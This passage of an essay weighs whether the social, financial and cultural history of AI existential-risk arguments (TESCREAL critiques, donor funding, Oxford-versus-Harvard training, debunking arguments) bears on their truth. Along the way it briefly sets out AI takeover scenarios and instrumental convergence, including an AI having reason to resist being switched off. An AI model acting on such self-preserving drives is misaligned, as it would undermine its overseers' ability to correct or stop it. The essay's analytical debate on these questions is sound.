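The DAIR paper names eight current or former billionaires who hold these ideologies or share their vision of the future. They are the donors Tallinn, Thiel, Musk, Buterin and Moskovitz, along with Altman, Andreessen and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. The paper says that together they have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle, and that this motivated much of the funding and research on AGI. The paper's research drew partly on journalists' reporting about financial links between organizations.

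Those links are real, but nearly all of the tens of billions must have gone somewhere other than MIRI, whose largest donors gave it millions. Much of the total was presumably investment in companies that build AI, so the claim is mainly about funding for AI development rather than for warnings about its risks.

Gebru also has a theory about why donors gave the money. She calls the outlook "a secular religion" that suits billionaires because it lets them keep their wealth instead of giving it up for people alive today, and believe that humanity needs their money and intellect. In her example, Musk can regard a racial discrimination case at his factory as a small matter compared with the survival of the species. If she is right, donors select causes that flatter them. Her theory is plausible, but her evidence is mostly the content of the ideology, not what donors have said about their choices.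 Brennan mentions that Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy also funds charities that mainly help people alive now, which fits the theory less well.

David Sacks's charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" also concerns funding and amplification, and probably some of the same donors. But Gebru and Torres think the money speeds up the building of AGI, whereas Sacks thinks it turns the public against AI. Both could be partly right. Tallinn, for example, paid for research on the dangers and also invested in Anthropic. A list of grants can't show which effect was larger, and showing that donors *manufactured* a concern requires finding people who would not have had it otherwise.

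Torres also pointed out that Luke Muehlhauser had worked for an organization that Thiel funded. *Against TESCREALISM* replies that by this logic a gift from Thiel would discredit the Red Cross. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks money taints its recipients, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's point that a few donors decided which organizations could exist. Donors can have that kind of influence on any organization, and the Red Cross would also be different if one man had paid most of its early salaries.

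### Why would technologists find the fear convincing?

Some critics focus more on why people in the technology industry found the arguments appealing than on who paid for them. These critiques mostly concern the amplification stage.

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described the Californian ideology in 1995, when they were writing about the early internet. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) connects their idea with the way AI executives talk. It describes the ideology as a blend of free-market principles and the belief that technology can liberate individuals and bypass inefficient political institutions. It treats this as an earlier form of what it calls techno-supremacy, the view that technological change is unstoppable and better than every other way of solving problems.

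This may well describe how executives promote AI, but it is an odd explanation for fear of AI, because someone who thinks technology is the best solution to every problem has no obvious reason to expect it to kill everyone. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* seems to recognize this difficulty, at least for longtermism, which it says can either motivate criticism based on existential risk or make AGI look necessary for humanity's future.

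The ideology better explains the early remedies. Yudkowsky opposed regulation in 2001, and Hibbard found no advocate of it among the speakers at the first Summit. People with a Californian distrust of government would prefer a better engineering project to a treaty. But Yudkowsky now supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, so he kept his fear of AI after giving up the Californian remedy.

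**Ted Chiang's corporations.** In December 2017, BuzzFeed News published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that improves itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says most people would find this absurd and asks why so many technologists don't. He answers that they know this behavior from their own companies, which pursue growth single-mindedly and ignore the damage. He had found it strange that these imaginary machines could solve problems no human could, but never considered whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations lack this insight too.

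Chiang thinks technologists' fear of AI is probably sincere, whereas others call it marketing. He thinks it comes from their inability to see moderation as a virtue, not from a real threat. If he is right, the essay explains why the arguments found a ready audience in Silicon Valley but not who came up with them, since Wiener's bottle factory example came from MIT and Bostrom's paperclip example from Oxford.

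Chiang's comparison may also give a reason to take the AI risk argument seriously. Omohundro has said that his drives apply to companies. If real organizations with very different products all try to grow, gather resources and avoid being shut down, then instrumental convergence has some examples outside science fiction. Chiang could reply that companies behave this way because people in a particular economic system run them, and that a machine need not do the same. That is a good reply, but it concerns how goals lead to behaviour rather than Silicon Valley.

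**Extinction would also harm the rich.** *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* reports another explanation, this one from AI ethics researchers. Biased algorithms mostly harm minorities, whereas members of an elite are "unlikely to experience harm" from AI unless everyone else does first, so extinction is the AI danger that a rich person can most easily imagine suffering. This would influence which risks wealthy people pay attention to and explain why they neglect biased software. But it doesn't change how large the extinction risk is, and extinction would harm minorities too.

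In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, covers a wider field. He criticizes what he calls an ideology of technological salvation, which treats every problem as technical and promises endless growth and escape from human limits, including death. Drawing partly on interviews with people who believe in these futures, he argues that the ideology gives billionaires a moral excuse for the power they already want. This argument also concerns amplification, since it explains why powerful people repeat certain stories. Becker also disputes the science, and those objections would matter just as much if billionaires had no interest in the subject.

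### Who gets heard

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made the closest study of how the community works, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a network of people who produce and certify knowledge together. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, AI safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and its members then carry its views into companies, universities and policy organizations.

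Suppose a student reads about AI risk on a forum, gets advice from a careers organization to work on it, and wins a prize for an essay. A few years later she is a safety researcher, a forecaster asks for her estimate of the danger, and people on the forum cite the forecast. Even if every step were honest, the forecast would partly measure who had stayed in the community, since a student who found the arguments unconvincing would probably have done something else.

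This claim concerns incubation and institutionalization, and the history of MIRI supports it. When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, it described LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, outsiders should be careful about treating agreement among AI safety researchers as independent confirmation. But they need not conclude that the researchers are mistaken, since many fields, including oncology, recruit people who already believe that the subject matters.

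Gebru is more concerned with the effects on everyone else. She told the Truthdig audience that ten years earlier people with these views were on the fringe of AI and she could avoid them, but they had since come to lead the funding and the largest companies, and were "preventing me from doing my job". She also recalled that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. One television interview is limited evidence, but it is relevant because it shows a famous scientist using one danger to play down another.

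The DAIR paper makes the stronger accusation that treating AGI as a safety problem lets the companies call themselves safety organizations while they make unsafe products, gather power and avoid responsibility. The harms it describes include environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres gives the example of Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour sorting through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. This criticism concerns a late stage of institutionalization, in which the arguments have become part of how an industry presents itself.

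The paper's own objection to AGI is an engineering one, that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with well-defined purposes. Yudkowsky wants people to stop trying to build AGI because he expects it to kill everyone. They would object to each other's reasons, but a government following either recommendation would tell the same companies to stop trying to build AGI.

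*Whose Safety?* asks which people the safety movement intends to save. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought presents one narrow conception of "Man" as though it were all of humanity. The paper argues that the TESCREAL promise to liberate humanity similarly leaves out Black and marginalized people. This claim about priorities does not depend on the eugenics story with which the paper introduces it, because a movement with impeccable origins could still plan a future that suited only some people.

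### The claims by stage

In the table, "disputes the arguments" means the critic also gives a reason to think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, apart from who believes in it.

| Critic | Claim | Stage | Evidence offered | What it would show | Disputes the arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR paper | The drive for AGI descends from eugenics | Before formulation | Histories of eugenics; transhumanist writings | Why some people want AGI | No |
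| DAIR paper | The seven ideologies share members | Incubation | Overlapping memberships | Early supporters were not independent of one another | No |
| DAIR paper | Billionaires fund the bundle | Funding | Financial links between organizations | Who could afford to build and publish | No |
| DAIR paper | Talk of safety protects companies | Institutionalization | Harm to workers, users and the environment | Companies benefit from the arguments | No |
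| *Whose Safety?* | The movement's "humanity" excludes Black people | Institutionalization | Wynter's theory; Gebru and Torres's history | Whose interests the movement serves | No |
| *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* | AI executives inherit the Californian ideology | Amplification | Executives' public language | How executives promote AI | No |
| Chiang | Technologists fear machines that resemble their companies | Amplification | The resemblance itself | Why the fear convinces them | Partly |
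| Becker | Visions of salvation excuse billionaires' power | Amplification | Interviews; scientific objections | Why powerful people repeat the visions | Yes |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Recruitment and research reinforce each other | Incubation, institutionalization | Four sites in the community | Agreement partly reflects who joined | No |
| Sacks and Weiss-Blatt | Donors manufactured the concern | Funding, amplification | Grants; a poll | Who made the concern popular | No |
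| Torres in Truthdig | No plausible way for AGI to kill everyone | None | The weakness of published scenarios | The risk is small or unintelligible | Yes |

The claim about ancestry concerns what came before the arguments were formulated, and most of the other critiques concern what happened afterwards. None is mainly about the formulation itself. The better critiques therefore mostly don't make the bare claim that the arguments "come from Silicon Valley", and the dates contradict that claim for at least the intelligence explosion.

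### The critics who say the arguments fail

Torres's case against the arguments depends much less on their origins than the acronym suggests. The Truthdig article distinguishes two meanings of "existential risk". The technical meaning is anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential, and Torres says the people who use the term this way imagine a future with posthumans, space colonies and up to 10^58 digital people. The ordinary meaning is the death of everyone.

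Torres thinks nobody should care about existential risk in the technical sense, because the utopia is unappealing and most of humanity would lose from it. The ideology does matter here, because it affects what people would sacrifice to avoid the risk. When somebody asked on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough people had to survive to form a viable population, so that there would still be a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Someone who gave no special weight to reaching the stars might accept far fewer deaths.

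Brennan answers that since 1945 governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers, and that Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, doesn't explain how to enforce it without some threat of force. Both points are fair, but Yudkowsky's answer shocks people because it gives a number of acceptable deaths, which is different from weighing a risk of war.

Torres says "of course you should" care about extinction in the ordinary sense, and then asks whether it is plausible. Torres used to find the arguments somewhat convincing, but now objects mainly that nobody has explained how an AGI could kill everyone. Bostrom imagined tiny factories that would release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once, and Yudkowsky imagined engineered bacteria that would kill the whole population at the same moment. Torres finds these scenarios far too weak to support such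 an extraordinary conclusion.

One reply is that we couldn't expect to foresee the methods of something far cleverer than us, just as a Neanderthal couldn't have foreseen an aeroplane. Torres objects that once we allow what is effectively magic, "anything goes", and the AGI might as easily save us. But I. J. Good's warning wasn't about a particular weapon, and a person can reasonably expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. Torres is right that this expectation needs a basis. Its basis is the claims about goals and resources, so a critic has to address those as well as the nanotechnology.

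Another reply is that even a tiny chance of extinction is worth worrying about because so much is at stake. Torres says the same reasoning would make you hand your wallet to a mugger who threatened to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe. Brennan agrees that such arguments are bad, but says hardly anybody relies on them, because the people who have reorganized their lives around AI risk generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. But more than a decade ago, an acquaintance told Gebru that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made stopping it the most important task in the world. So the bad argument does circulate, and it probably put at least one influential AI researcher off the subject, but refuting it doesn't challenge people who think the chance is large.

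Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual, because whether you worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether you think AI might drive us extinct in 30 years. That seems right about extinction, but it passes too quickly over the disagreement about whose vision of the future should win. Brennan ends by saying that Torres's critique "comes from an even more unappealing place", a rejection of technological progress. Readers who object to dismissing AI risk arguments because of their origins should find this unpersuasive too.

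A weaker critique only states where the arguments came from and denies that they have support. In *Against TESCREALISM*, Adelstein quotes an article by Dave Troy in the *Washington Spectator*, which says that alarm about AI originates in science fiction and that no empirical evidence supports it. Adelstein answers that the arguments came from "lots of smart people" and that instrumental convergence shows that nearly any goal would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity. The first point is also an appeal to the arguments' origin. The second describes the thesis more strongly than Bostrom does, since he says only that agents would have reason to threaten people in many situations. Neither Troy nor Adelstein helps the reader much in judging the premises.

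### Can critics treat it as one movement?

A critic could object to sorting the critiques by stage, because the people who developed the arguments also founded the organizations and found the donors. Torres describes the TESCREAL bundle as continuous from the late 1980s to the present.

That description is reasonable for the orthogonality thesis and parts of instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky met his first donors through the Extropians mailing list. Bostrom wrote to the same list, and he named both arguments while at an institute that later took money from Tallinn and Musk. The description fits less well for Omohundro, who had his own company.

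The connections also reach some of the scientists who joined later. Gebru says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, was originally part of the bundle. She thinks Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, who had become interested in AI risk partly through the Singularity Summits. If she is right, a historian could trace the idea from Yudkowsky's institute through Tegmark to Bengio. But people usually hear good arguments from somebody, so we can't tell from this route whether Bengio had good reasons to accept the idea. Torres recalls that the community had found it hard to persuade either Hinton or Bengio, which suggests that repetition alone did not convince them.

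The cultural-origin critiques do not explain where the idea of an intelligence explosion came from. By Torres's dating, the bundle began about 30 years after Good's lecture, so a critic can say at most that the movement adopted him as a forerunner.

Suppose the shipping heir in the Kraków example had been one of the eight people in the original seminar. It would then be fair to call Kraków and Chicago a single movement, and to ask whether the seminar had ever been a demanding audience. Somebody who thought the heir's money had affected the proof would still have to find the line it changed. Critics of AI risk can sometimes do this, as with the solar system full of computers in *Creating Friendly AI* or the newer parts of *Superintelligence*, but they can't do it for Good's argument.

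## When does the history of an argument count against it?

Critics argue that most people who worry about AI picked up the worry from one another, in a small circle with its own culture and donors. Even if they are right, that may not be a reason to be less confident that AI is dangerous, because where an idea comes from rarely has anything to do with whether it is true. Many logic textbooks would treat this as a rule without exceptions, but there are exceptions, and some of them apply to AI.

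### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, dates the term "genetic fallacy" to 1934, when Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used it for two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as in speculation about how "primitive" humans must have invented religion. The other is to substitute the history of a science, an art or an institution for an analysis of its logical structure. A critic who answers an AI risk argument only by describing the Extropians mailing list makes the second mistake.

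Four years later, Hans Reichenbach introduced the standard terms for avoiding it. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he separated the "context of discovery", meaning how someone arrived at a theory, from the "context of justification", meaning whether the theory has good support. Kekulé's dream about the snake belongs to the first, and the chemists' tests of his benzene ring to the second. Reichenbach wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin".

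The same reasoning applies to accepting a belief because of its origin. Klement notices that some textbooks define the fallacy only as rejecting a belief on those grounds, but explain it by saying that origins are irrelevant, which would rule out both. He imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control because she learned from a study that she would otherwise lose the election. Concluding from this that her position is wrong would be a mistake. If the position had instead cost her campaign donations, voters might admire her courage, but concluding that she was right would be just as much of a mistake.

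### Causes that bear on the truth

Reichenbach's distinction is too strict if it means that the causes of a belief never matter. Margaret Crouch published *A "Limited" Defense of the Genetic Fallacy* in 1993, and Klement's defence of genetic reasoning is also limited.

Often a cause of a belief is also a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who thinks his friend Tom has a son because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory partly explains the belief and also supports it. More generally, according to Klement, if a process usually produces true beliefs, learning that a belief came from that process is evidence for the belief. A person who sees a cat on a mat in daylight, from a few feet away, is probably right about the cat. The LessWrong post *The Genetic Fallacy* uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People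 trust its moves because they understand how its code searches through the possibilities, even though they could never do the search themselves.

It is much harder to argue from a belief's source that it is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no reason to think it false. The source would have to be what Klement calls "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones. His example is teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. Such sources are rare, so a belief's history can support it more often than refute it.

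A critic who wants to show from history alone that AI is safe would therefore have to show that the people who worry about it are usually wrong about such things, not just that they are self-interested or odd. Silicon Valley's failure to deliver many of the technologies it promised is weak evidence that these warnings are wrong, because those were mostly promises of success.

The history of an argument can also be used against it when the argument already depends on history. Suppose somebody says that the best explanation for why so many people share a moral intuition is that it is true. Klement thinks it is fair to reply that their upbringing explains it better. This doesn't show that the intuition is wrong, but it removes the reason the speaker gave for trusting it. Similarly, when Adelstein defended AI risk arguments by saying that they came from "lots of smart people", a critic could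 fairly have replied that many of those people read the same forum and went to the same conferences. That reply wouldn't address his other point, about instrumental convergence.

### Cohen goes to Oxford

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen of 1934) chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He came to believe in the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, because it is true solely because of what its words mean, and "Ophthalmologists are rich" as an example of a synthetic one, because its truth also depends on how much ophthalmologists earn.

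Philosophers disagree about whether this distinction is sound. Cohen later realized that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept it, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. In some sense, he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford. He found this "disturbing", since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

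Cohen's case is harder than the eight-ball case. He had studied the arguments and found them convincing, but people at Harvard had studied them too and were not convinced. Telling him to ignore the history and look at the arguments wouldn't help, because his training may have affected how good they looked to him.

Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Everyone's beliefs reflect such influences, so they can't all be reasons for doubt, but some are. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons could simply count it as luck that his upbringing had led him to the truth. Vavova replies that if you learned that somebody had hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, it would be absurd to keep believing it and congratulate yourself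 on your luck.

Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. You conclude that they do and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email you to say that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to interpret the data in a particular way, and that everyone in that half reached the conclusion the images suggested. They can't tell you which half you were in.

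You now have roughly a 50 percent chance of having misread the data. You can't find out by looking at the data again, because they would seem convincing to you whether or not you had misread them. The experimenter can go on trusting her own judgment, because although somebody might conceivably have primed her too, she has no particular reason to think so.

Vavova concludes that you should become less confident to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that you need independent proof of your own reliability before you can believe anything. White had worried that demanding independent support leads to complete scepticism, and the stricter rule would, because nobody can set aside all of their beliefs at once.

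By Vavova's standard, Cohen should probably have been less sure. He thought Harvard and Oxford were equally good at training philosophers, but they had led their students to opposite conclusions. One of them had therefore misled its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. His confidence could have been justified if W. V. Quine had been a charismatic teacher at Harvard and A. J. Ayer a dull one at Oxford, because Cohen could then have suspected that the Harvard students were just following Quine. Vavova doesn't claim that this was so.

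Imagine two computer science students in 2009. One spends the summer at the Singularity Institute's house in Santa Clara and comes away expecting an intelligence explosion. Her friend spends it in a university laboratory where nobody takes the idea seriously, and comes away thinking it is silly. Both have read Good. If they had swapped summers, each might well have the other's opinion. Unless the first student has some independent reason to think the house was the better place to learn about the question, she should be less sure of her view. The same applies to her friend, since the people around her also shared her opinion. Critics of AI risk arguments usually apply this reasoning only to people like the first student.

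### Two doubts about irrelevant influences

White thinks irrelevant influences on a belief matter only because they point to disagreement. On his view, Cohen's problem was that many able philosophers disagreed with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, people who found out should be alarmed even though nobody disagreed with them. She seems right, but White's view fits many ordinary cases. If it also fits the case of AI risk, saying that people got their beliefs from Silicon Valley adds little to saying that many informed people elsewhere disagree, and a critic can make the second point without any history.

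Srinivasan is more pessimistic about the whole approach. She thinks the best version of the complaint is that the belief came from an unsafe method, meaning one that could easily have led to a false belief. But people have to agree on what the method was. In her example, a critic says that she is a feminist only because of her political education. She answers that her views come from reflecting on women's experiences, not simply from believing her teachers. The critic replies that her trust in this reflection presupposes the feminism in dispute, but the critic's own description of her method presupposes that the reflection was worthless. A critic who says that a programmer fears AI because he reads LessWrong could easily have the same exchange with the programmer, who might answer that he followed an argument he happened to find there.

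She also thinks such complaints tend to undermine themselves. People's beliefs about what counts as knowledge also depend on their training, and she observes that philosophers are much more likely to accept the rule about safe methods if they trained at Oxford in recent years. A critic who thinks engineers' fears reflect Californian culture also learned to look for such explanations somewhere, perhaps in a sociology department. The critic may still be right, but can't apply the test only to engineers.

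### The debunking argument in steps

A debunking argument is the careful version of the complaint about origins. Applied to AI risk, it would go like this:

1. People in a certain milieu believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic because of features of that milieu, such as its science fiction, its donors or its habits of argument.
2. Those features would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
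3. So the fact that these people hold the belief is no evidence that it is true.
4. So anyone who believed it only because they do, or because of a hunch picked up from them, no longer has a reason to believe it.

Srinivasan calls the condition in step 2 "alethic indifference", after the Greek word for truth. Her oldest example comes from the philosopher Xenophanes, who said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. He implied that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies because they had human bodies themselves. If so, Greek opinion is no guide to what the gods look like, though the gods might still look human.

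The argument stops at step 4. People are often tempted to add a fifth step, concluding that AI is not dangerous, but the first four steps don't support it. Step 4 also applies only to people who had no other reason for their belief.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that need evidence. The evidence for step 1 must be about how the believers came to believe, which may differ from the history of the argument. Californian culture cannot explain why Good expected an intelligence explosion in 1958, when he was working for the British government. It might explain why an engineer who moved to Berkeley in 2015 expected one, since she could have picked up the idea from the people around her, but even fully debunking her belief would not count against Good's.

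For step 2, a critic would have to show that people in the milieu would have kept believing even if the premises had been bad. The evidence is mixed. The Singularity Institute recruited from the readers of its own writers' posts, which supports the critic. But Yudkowsky gave up his belief that any superintelligence would be good, although his plans depended on it, and Hanson spent two months arguing against a sudden intelligence explosion on the blog where Yudkowsky was defending the idea. Both cases are some evidence that people there could challenge or abandon bad premises.

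### Working the numbers

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update on the evidence, you multiply your earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose someone gives a claim about AI a probability of 0.2, so her odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. She then learns that the claim came from a particular community.

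| Chance of the milieu producing the claim if it is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A successful debunking argument puts her in the third row. The milieu would produce the claim equally often whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 0.2. This holds whether the milieu produces such claims half the time or nearly always, as long as the first two columns match. Her probability would fall to 0 only if the milieu could never produce the claim when it was true, and nobody has suggested that about California.

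Debunking can still change someone's mind a good deal. Suppose she had started with the first row and gone from 0.2 to 0.5 because she thought people in the milieu were good judges. If she then learns that they would have made the claim whether or not it was true, she should go back to 0.2. This withdraws the credit she gave the claim for its supporters, although she might naturally say that history had counted against it. To go below 0.2, she would need a reason to think the milieu is anti-reliable, as in the fourth row.

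The 0.2 is only an illustration. A real starting point would have to come from the premises and any evidence for them. If she based her 0.2 partly on the milieu's opinion, she would have to remove that influence too, and the result might be lower or higher.

### What a reader can check

How much an argument's history matters depends on what the reader has to take on trust. She can follow for herself why the pi program would have a reason to stay switched on, and the inference would be just as good if a tobacco company had paid for it. But in 1962 Good said it was "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If she accepts that estimate because it was Good's, she is trusting him, and it matters how he arrived at it.

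Many premises fall somewhere in between, because people accept them on intuition. A programmer may find it obvious that a mind could have any goal. If he finds it obvious because he spends his days giving arbitrary goals to programs, he should ask whether a biologist who studies animals would agree. Chiang's suggestion that technologists see their own companies in these imaginary machines is most useful here, because it gives them a reason to distrust their sense of what is natural. It gives them no reason to think the premise is false, and the biologist's intuitions are also shaped by the work they do.

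People also make mistakes when they check inferences. Klement imagines that he has just finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem. Normally he could trust his judgment that the proof is sound, because he is usually right about such things. He would have less reason to trust it if he had written the proof under great stress or under pressure to publish. The sensible response would be to recheck the proof or give it to somebody who was under no such pressure. In the Kraków example, the heir's money might be a reason to send the third lemma to a mathematician in Lagos, but it would not be a reason to reject the lemma.

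But going through an argument again did not end the disagreement between Oxford and Harvard. The two groups presumably agreed about most of the small steps but disagreed about how much weight to give competing considerations. AI risk arguments require the same kind of weighing to judge how quickly improvements would compound, or how closely a real system would resemble an agent with a single goal. A person's training and friends are most likely to have affected these judgments, and much less likely to have affected their view of whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

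The LessWrong post ends with the rule that you should be "extremely suspicious" if you still believe the early suggestions of a source you later rejected. Yudkowsky is a test case, because by 2008 he had rejected much of what he once believed about superintelligence, including the hope that it would discover the meaning of life, but he still expected that a self-improving machine could become powerful very quickly. By the post's rule, that expectation was worth re-examining, as he and Hanson did in their debate.

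### Good's reputation and Bostrom's referees

Defenders of the arguments can misuse history too, by treating the standing of the people who first made them as proof. Srinivasan asks why a "good" pedigree should reflect well on an idea at all. Klement would answer that it should if the source is usually right about the subject. Good was an expert in statistics and codebreaking, but in 1958 nobody had a record of correct forecasts about machines that design machines.

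In that year's lecture he guessed that a mechanical brain would be of little use below some critical size. He was wrong, because chess programs and language models were useful while they still fell far short of people in many ways. One bad guess doesn't refute the rest of what he said, but it is a reason not to accept his claims on his authority alone.

Wiener is an even more awkward authority to cite for the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis allows complete intelligence and complete obedience to go together, and he denied that they could. Someone who accepted the thesis because the founder of cybernetics worried about machines would have to reject it on the same authority. The two men's reputations do show that some respected scientists took the danger seriously before there was an AI industry, which is a good reply to the claim that only salesmen and science fiction fans have ever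 believed in it.

Peer review is another kind of pedigree. Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in a philosophy journal while he worked at Oxford, but the journal's editors, not the university, decided whether to publish the paper. Editors normally ask a few specialists to look for gaps in the reasoning, unclear terms and earlier work that the author has missed. In philosophy, a referee can recommend a paper while thinking that its conclusion is false, because the referee is judging whether the paper is a competent contribution to a debate. Philosophers have published refereed papers for and against the analytic/synthetic distinction for decades, so some of those papers must have reached false conclusions.

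Peer review lets a reader who isn't a philosopher be more confident that a paper contains no elementary blunder and that people who know the subject found it worth answering. It also makes the author settle on a definite claim, which is easier to criticize. But even if acceptance by a journal doubled the odds that a paper's conclusion was true, which is a generous assumption, a probability of 0.2 would rise only to 0.33. Referees can't check how a machine will behave before anyone has built it. They also add less when they share the author's training, so an Oxford referee would have been a poor safeguard against whatever had influenced Cohen.

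### Explaining the sceptics away

People who accept AI risk arguments sometimes explain their opponents' beliefs by their causes, as cultural critics do with theirs. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubt about AI risk with doubt about climate change, and looks for its causes in order to suggest ways to reduce it among AI researchers. He says that some doubters have no relevant training, some haven't read the literature, and some are experts in a different subject, just as someone who knows all about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also says that many researchers have careers, reputations and stock options that depend on the unobstructed development of AI, and notes that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Finally, he cites the researcher Seth Baum's psychological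 explanation that the prospect of a machine cleverer than any human may threaten people's sense of their own worth.

All of this could be true of many sceptics. But if a researcher would deny the danger whether or not it existed, her denial also has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. The tobacco companies' assurances were uninformative for the same reason, and doctors still had to study smokers to find out that cigarettes cause cancer.

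The explanations also fit some sceptics badly. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Yampolskiy uses the panel as an example of people who dismiss the risk. By the account he quotes, it was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, but its members had reviewed earlier writings on the idea, so they were not simply ignorant of the literature. Anyone who thinks they were wrong would do better to ask for their reasons.

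To his credit, Yampolskiy calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and accepts that there is less evidence about future superintelligent systems than about existing ones. He also sorts their objections into six categories and replies to them. When they say that superintelligence is too far away to worry about, he answers that working out how to make it safe may take even longer. That is an argument about the subject, and a sceptic can respond to it without discussing anyone's financial interests. Another objection is that most AI researchers aren't worried, and he is less fair when he files it under "biased objections". The researchers may be poor judges of the question, but he would need to show that separately.

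Gebru says billionaires believe in these dangers because the belief flatters them, and Yampolskiy says researchers doubt the dangers because the doubt protects their work. Both explanations may be correct. If so, a reader who started with a probability of 0.2 that the dangers are real should give no weight to either group's beliefs, and her estimate should stay at 0.2.

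## Can money distort a debate without making its arguments false?

Gebru and Yampolskiy both argue that interests affected what particular people believe, Gebru about the billionaires and Yampolskiy about the sceptics. But money can also bias a field without changing anyone's beliefs. Funders decide whom to hire, which questions those people have time to pursue, and which results reach an audience. A researcher who has never taken a bribe or hidden a doubt may still be one of ten people whom a donor picked out of a hundred because of what they already thought.

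Philosophers of science have mostly studied this in medicine, where people can often find out later who was right.

### Hiring people who already agree

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, start with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, and around 1980 many cardiologists hoped that suppressing it would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could sometimes make the problem worse, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful. They checked whether the heartbeat became regular. This took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

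Drug companies approached the hopeful researchers and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and soon even researchers without company money were using the cheaper measure. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

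Morganroth's views were the same before and after the companies paid him, and several researchers with company funding helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Still, a reader might suspect that the money had influenced them unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which funding cannot affect what anyone believes:

1. Twenty researchers repeatedly choose between two treatments. A works 50 percent of the time and B works 45 percent of the time, but the researchers don't know this. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, and updates her opinion correctly on her own results and those of her contacts.
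2. The researchers measure success in slightly different ways, so some of their methods make B look better than it is.
3. Now and then a researcher leaves. Her replacement copies the method of somebody already there, and is more likely to copy a person who runs many experiments.
4. A company that sells B pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method flatters B by more than a set amount.

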